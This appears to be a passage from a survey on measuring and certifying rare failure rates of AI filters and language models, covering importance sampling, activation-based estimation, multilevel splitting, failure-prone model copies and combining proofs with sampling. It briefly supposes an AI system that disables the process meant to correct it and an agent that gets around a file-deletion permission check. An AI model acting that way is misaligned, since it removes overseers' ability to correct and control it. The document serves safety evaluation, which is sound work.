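Most drift is gradual, and developers can keep up with it by labelling recent messages, retraining the filter and testing it again. If no kind of message becomes more than 1.1 times as common in a week, the filter's failure rate is at most 1.1 times the bound certified a week earlier. After a year without a new test, the factor could be 1.1^52, or about 142.

Online learning theory offers guarantees that need no assumption about where the inputs come from. Suppose a list of a million filters includes one that is right about every message that will arrive. For each message, the developer takes a majority vote among the filters that have made no mistakes so far, and then learns the correct label. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining filters were wrong, and the developer drops them. Since the perfect filter always remains, the list can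 be halved at most 19 times, so the vote makes at most 19 mistakes, even if an attacker picks every message. Over ten million messages, the error rate is below 1 in 500,000.

A real list of filters rarely includes a perfect one, but related methods still guarantee an average error not much higher than that of the best filter on the list. These methods require someone to find out the correct labels, which is hard for harmful messages that got through unnoticed.

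This works well against distribution shift in many uses, because the total number of errors is what matters and each error helps prevent later ones. It is inadequate when a single failure is unacceptable, because the guarantee of at most 19 mistakes doesn't limit how bad each one is or how soon the first occurs. If a system controlling something important fails irreversibly, there may be no chance to retrain it. The failure might even be that the system disables the process meant to correct it.

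To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, a classifier must have a failure rate of at most about 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, certifying that rate would take 300 billion error-free examples, and B times as many if any input could become up to B times as common in the new data.

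## Can rare failure rates be measured with fewer samples?

Nobody can label 300 billion examples, so researchers have looked for ways to measure rare failures with far fewer. A tester can choose which inputs to try, look at a network's internal calculations as well as its answers, or assume that rare failures follow a pattern visible in more common ones. Most of these methods need a program to judge each output, because people would be too slow.

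These methods usually estimate the failure rate but don't certify an upper bound on it. An estimate of 1 in a billion can be far too low, and the number alone doesn't show how often such estimates are far too low.

Choosing which inputs to test doesn't by itself let a tester certify a failure rate below the limit set by the sample size. If the failures are scattered at random among equally rare messages, a hand-picked test is as likely to miss them all as a random one. Choosing inputs helps only if the tester knows something about where the failures are.

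### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution Q in which failures are more common than in the ordinary distribution D, then corrects for the difference:

failure rate under D = average, over x drawn from Q, of (D(x)/Q(x)) · fail(x)

Here fail(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The identity holds because Q(x) times the weight D(x)/Q(x) is D(x). Q must give nonzero probability to every input that can occur under D and cause a failure.

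Suppose one message in 10,000 contains computer code, and a filter fails on 1% of those messages and on no others, so its failure rate is 1 in a million. A tester samples 10,000 messages so that half contain code, and finds about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the true share of messages with code divided by their share in the sample, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 · 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would take 50 million messages to find as many failures.

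The estimate is right on average for any valid Q, but it can be wrong in nearly every sample. Suppose the filter also fails on every message in an unusual format, which accounts for 1 in 100,000 messages and never includes code. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. The tester's sample has a 95% chance of containing no message in that format, in which case the estimate is about 1 in a million. Most of the remaining samples contain one such message, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. If the format caused all of the filter's failures, 95% of samples would give an estimate of zero.

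A certificate has to allow for failures like these. If no weight is larger than W, a test of n messages without a failure certifies a rate of at most about 3W/n at 95% confidence, for the same reason that a failure rate can grow at most B-fold when inputs change. W is at least 1, because D can't give every input a lower probability than Q does. An importance sample without failures therefore never certifies a lower rate than an ordinary failure-free test of the same size. In the example, the filter made no errors on about 5,000 messages without code, which shows only that it fails on at most 0.06% of such messages. That bound is 600 times the estimate. Ray and Thakkar likewise point out that rare-event methods usually give an estimate, or an interval that is valid only for large samples, and need a separate finite-sample bound before they can certify anything.

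### A test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods for estimating how often a language model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The models had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish text or Python code.

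The reference probabilities came from running each model on 2^32 inputs per distribution, about 4.3 billion. The 256 tokens chosen as targets had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could make only 2^16 model calls, or 65,536, so ordinary sampling would usually never produce the target token. The reference values for the rarest tokens are rough, since an output with a probability of 1 in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

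Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. The first, simpler form adjusts the probability of each input token separately, while the second also accounts for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, which they attribute to larger models responding more to combinations.

They also tried activation extrapolation, which uses a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The better version records the activations for many random inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, and calculates what share of the combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest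 score.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method that recombines activations. Both were better than ordinary sampling. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs and some may be impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, so importance sampling would give that hash an estimated probability of zero. But hashes behave like random 256-bit strings, so the probability is easy to estimate at 2^(−256).

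Their other reason is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate from activations, by contrast, could lower the chance of failures that no search has found.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives an example of such an estimate. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40). But if they always occur together, the probability is 1 in 100. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, and testing each feature separately can't confirm it.

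A later method from the same organisation needs no samples for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a formula for the distribution of inputs and calculate approximately how each layer changes it. In networks with four hidden layers, they estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. The typical error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than 1 in 5,695, and the method remained the best of those compared until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

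These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training adds structure to the weights that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks would need information about the training process. The calculation also requires a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for real messages.

### Approaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one input in ten comes within a certain distance of causing a failure, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on through nine stages, the last of which is failure itself. The failure rate is then 0.1^9, or 1 in a billion. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 samples at each stage would estimate this rate with a standard error of about 28% of its value.

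At each stage, splitting discards the samples farthest from failure, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies to get new samples. Text is hard to change in small steps, so Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to activations in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using the same models and target tokens as Wu and Hilton. They first had to fit a distribution to the activations, and they chose one in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. The method therefore estimates the failure rate under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the region where failures occur. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their method's worst underestimates to this mismatch.

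Whether splitting beats the earlier methods depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton's score, for a true probability p and an estimate q, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has no finite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

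When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. That tendency suits a cautious tester, but it comes from treating related quantities as independent and isn't guaranteed, so the same method might underestimate on another model.

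### Sampling from a more failure-prone copy

These tests used random inputs and a model that always gives its top choice. Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

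To estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples, researchers made a copy of each model, modified to give harmful answers more often. They sampled from the copy and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

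The copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this, for example, by blending some of the original's word probabilities into the copy's. But some of these answers, like the unusual format in the filter example, may still be too unlikely to appear in 500 samples.

Their evidence is also limited to fairly common failures. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples and left out questions with no harmful answer in those samples. A question with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore usually be left out, and if it was included, its reference value would be at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 samples can't check. Another language model judges the answers, and at such low rates its false alarms can outnumber the real failures, as wrong labels can in an ordinary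 test.

Small changes in wording can change the failure rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Even an exact failure rate for one question therefore gives little assurance about similar questions.

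Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested a related method on much rarer events. They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate reliably by other means, some as low as 1 in a billion. Their method also samples from a modified copy, but it doesn't need any examples of the event to make one. One group of events depended on particular tokens appearing in the output. For those in this group with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to make the copy.

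The estimates still vary widely. With 128 samples from a copy of the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true probability could easily be 1 in 10 million. Yang and colleagues also explain that pushing a copy towards failure can make the estimate worse. The copy may learn to fail mostly in the ways that are easiest to find, while other kinds of failure remain rare in its output. The estimate is then too low in most runs and far too high in the few where one of these rarer failures appears.

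### Reallocating samples during generation

Weighted ensemble sampling estimates the failure rate using the original model rather than a modified copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model generate many answers in parallel and pause it at regular intervals. At each pause, they group similar partial answers, make extra copies of answers in groups that have few, and drop some from groups that have many. They weight the remaining answers so that each group's total probability stays the same. For example, if a partial answer with a weight of 1 in 1,000 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1 in 10,000. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished answers that count as failures.

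They proved that this estimate is right on average for any way of grouping the answers. But a poor grouping makes it vary more. In one experiment, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a continuation that a classifier scored as toxic. This happened 13 times in 1,048,576 ordinary samples, or about 12 times per million. They then gave each method 14,336 samples and repeated each many times. The row for ordinary sampling below comes from the binomial distribution:

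| Method | Average estimate, per million | Standard deviation, per million | Share of runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 12 | 29 | 84% |
| More failure-prone copy | 17 | 37 | 11% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then by toxicity score | 13 | 20 | 3% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21 | 70 | 91% |

The best grouping rarely gave an estimate of zero, but it was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimate's standard deviation was still larger than the rate itself, so a single run could be far off. Estimates from the failure-prone copy, made by the method of Angell and colleagues, varied more than those from ordinary sampling would, so that method's advantage of 10 to 20 times on harmful questions doesn't carry over to every kind of failure.

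Weighted ensemble sampling is more accurate than sampling from the failure-prone copy when the definition of failure changes after the test. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 per million. When they re-estimated the rate from their existing samples, the weighted ensemble gave 285 per million. The failure-prone copy gave only 121, because its samples were concentrated on answers that met the original definition.

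### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

Even if a tester could measure the rate for every test question exactly, users would ask questions that weren't in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of these will be. For each test question they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refused every time. They then assume that the highest p among n questions follows a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events:

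−ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line as ln n increases

They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions. Suppose the highest probability, p, is typically 1 in a million among 10 questions and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The line predicts the same proportional fall for each further hundredfold increase in questions. The forecast for p is about 1 in 460 among 100,000 questions and 1 in 60 among 10 million.

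Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst question were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

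In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples. Angell and colleagues propose using their own estimates in place of these single-phrase probabilities.

The forecast also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution and that the line continues beyond the data. A test of 900 questions could easily miss a rare phrase that always produces a harmful answer, and the ten highest values would contain no sign of it. The straight line is a reasonable guess if risk increases gradually, but it can't rule out a sudden jump.

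### Combining proof with sampling

A proof can rule out such jumps. Suppose someone proves that a program can't fail except on a region of inputs with total probability w. The overall failure rate is then w times the failure rate inside the region, so a tester who wants to certify a rate τ needs a clean test of only about

n = 3w/τ

inputs from the region, at 95% confidence. This gives a certificate, because the proof covers every input outside the region. For a target of 1 in a billion, Ray and Thakkar calculate:

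| Probability of the region that the proof leaves open | Error-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | none |

One example is a program that reports "safe" when its input is below 50 and runs a more complicated check otherwise. Only about one input in 176 reaches the check. An automated solver proves that inputs below 50 all take the same path, so the tester can sample only inputs that reach the check.

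This method reduces the number of inputs needed only if the tester can draw them directly from the open region. If they have to come from ordinary traffic, collecting 3 million inputs from a region with a probability of 1 in 1,000 still takes about 3 billion messages, although only the 3 million need labels. The tester also has to know w, or an upper limit on it. Ray and Thakkar calculate w from a known input distribution. For real messages, a tester could bound it by counting how many unlabelled messages fall in the region.

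In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on 126 small programs from a software verification competition, the combined method found the exact failure rate for 59, which sampling alone can never do. But sampling alone gave narrower intervals on 62 of the programs, because the solver often failed to settle enough of the inputs. They started with 601 programs and excluded many, including 158 with features their tool doesn't support, such as floating-point numbers, and 147 that took too long to analyze.

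Neural networks normally calculate with floating-point numbers, so this tool can't analyse them. Other tools can, but they mostly prove narrower properties, such as that an image classifier gives the same answer for every sufficiently small change to one particular image. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, proofs about a filter would have to cover at least 99.9% of the messages users write. They would also need a formal definition of "harmful", and for most messages the only definition available is people's judgement.

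It is easier to prove things about the ordinary code surrounding a network than about the network itself. Suppose a program lets an AI agent delete files only in tasks where the user has given permission, which happens in 1 task in 1,000. If the agent can't get around the permission check, a tester would need about 3,000 error-free tasks with permission, instead of 3 million ordinary ones, to certify that the agent wrongly deletes files in at most 1 task in a million.
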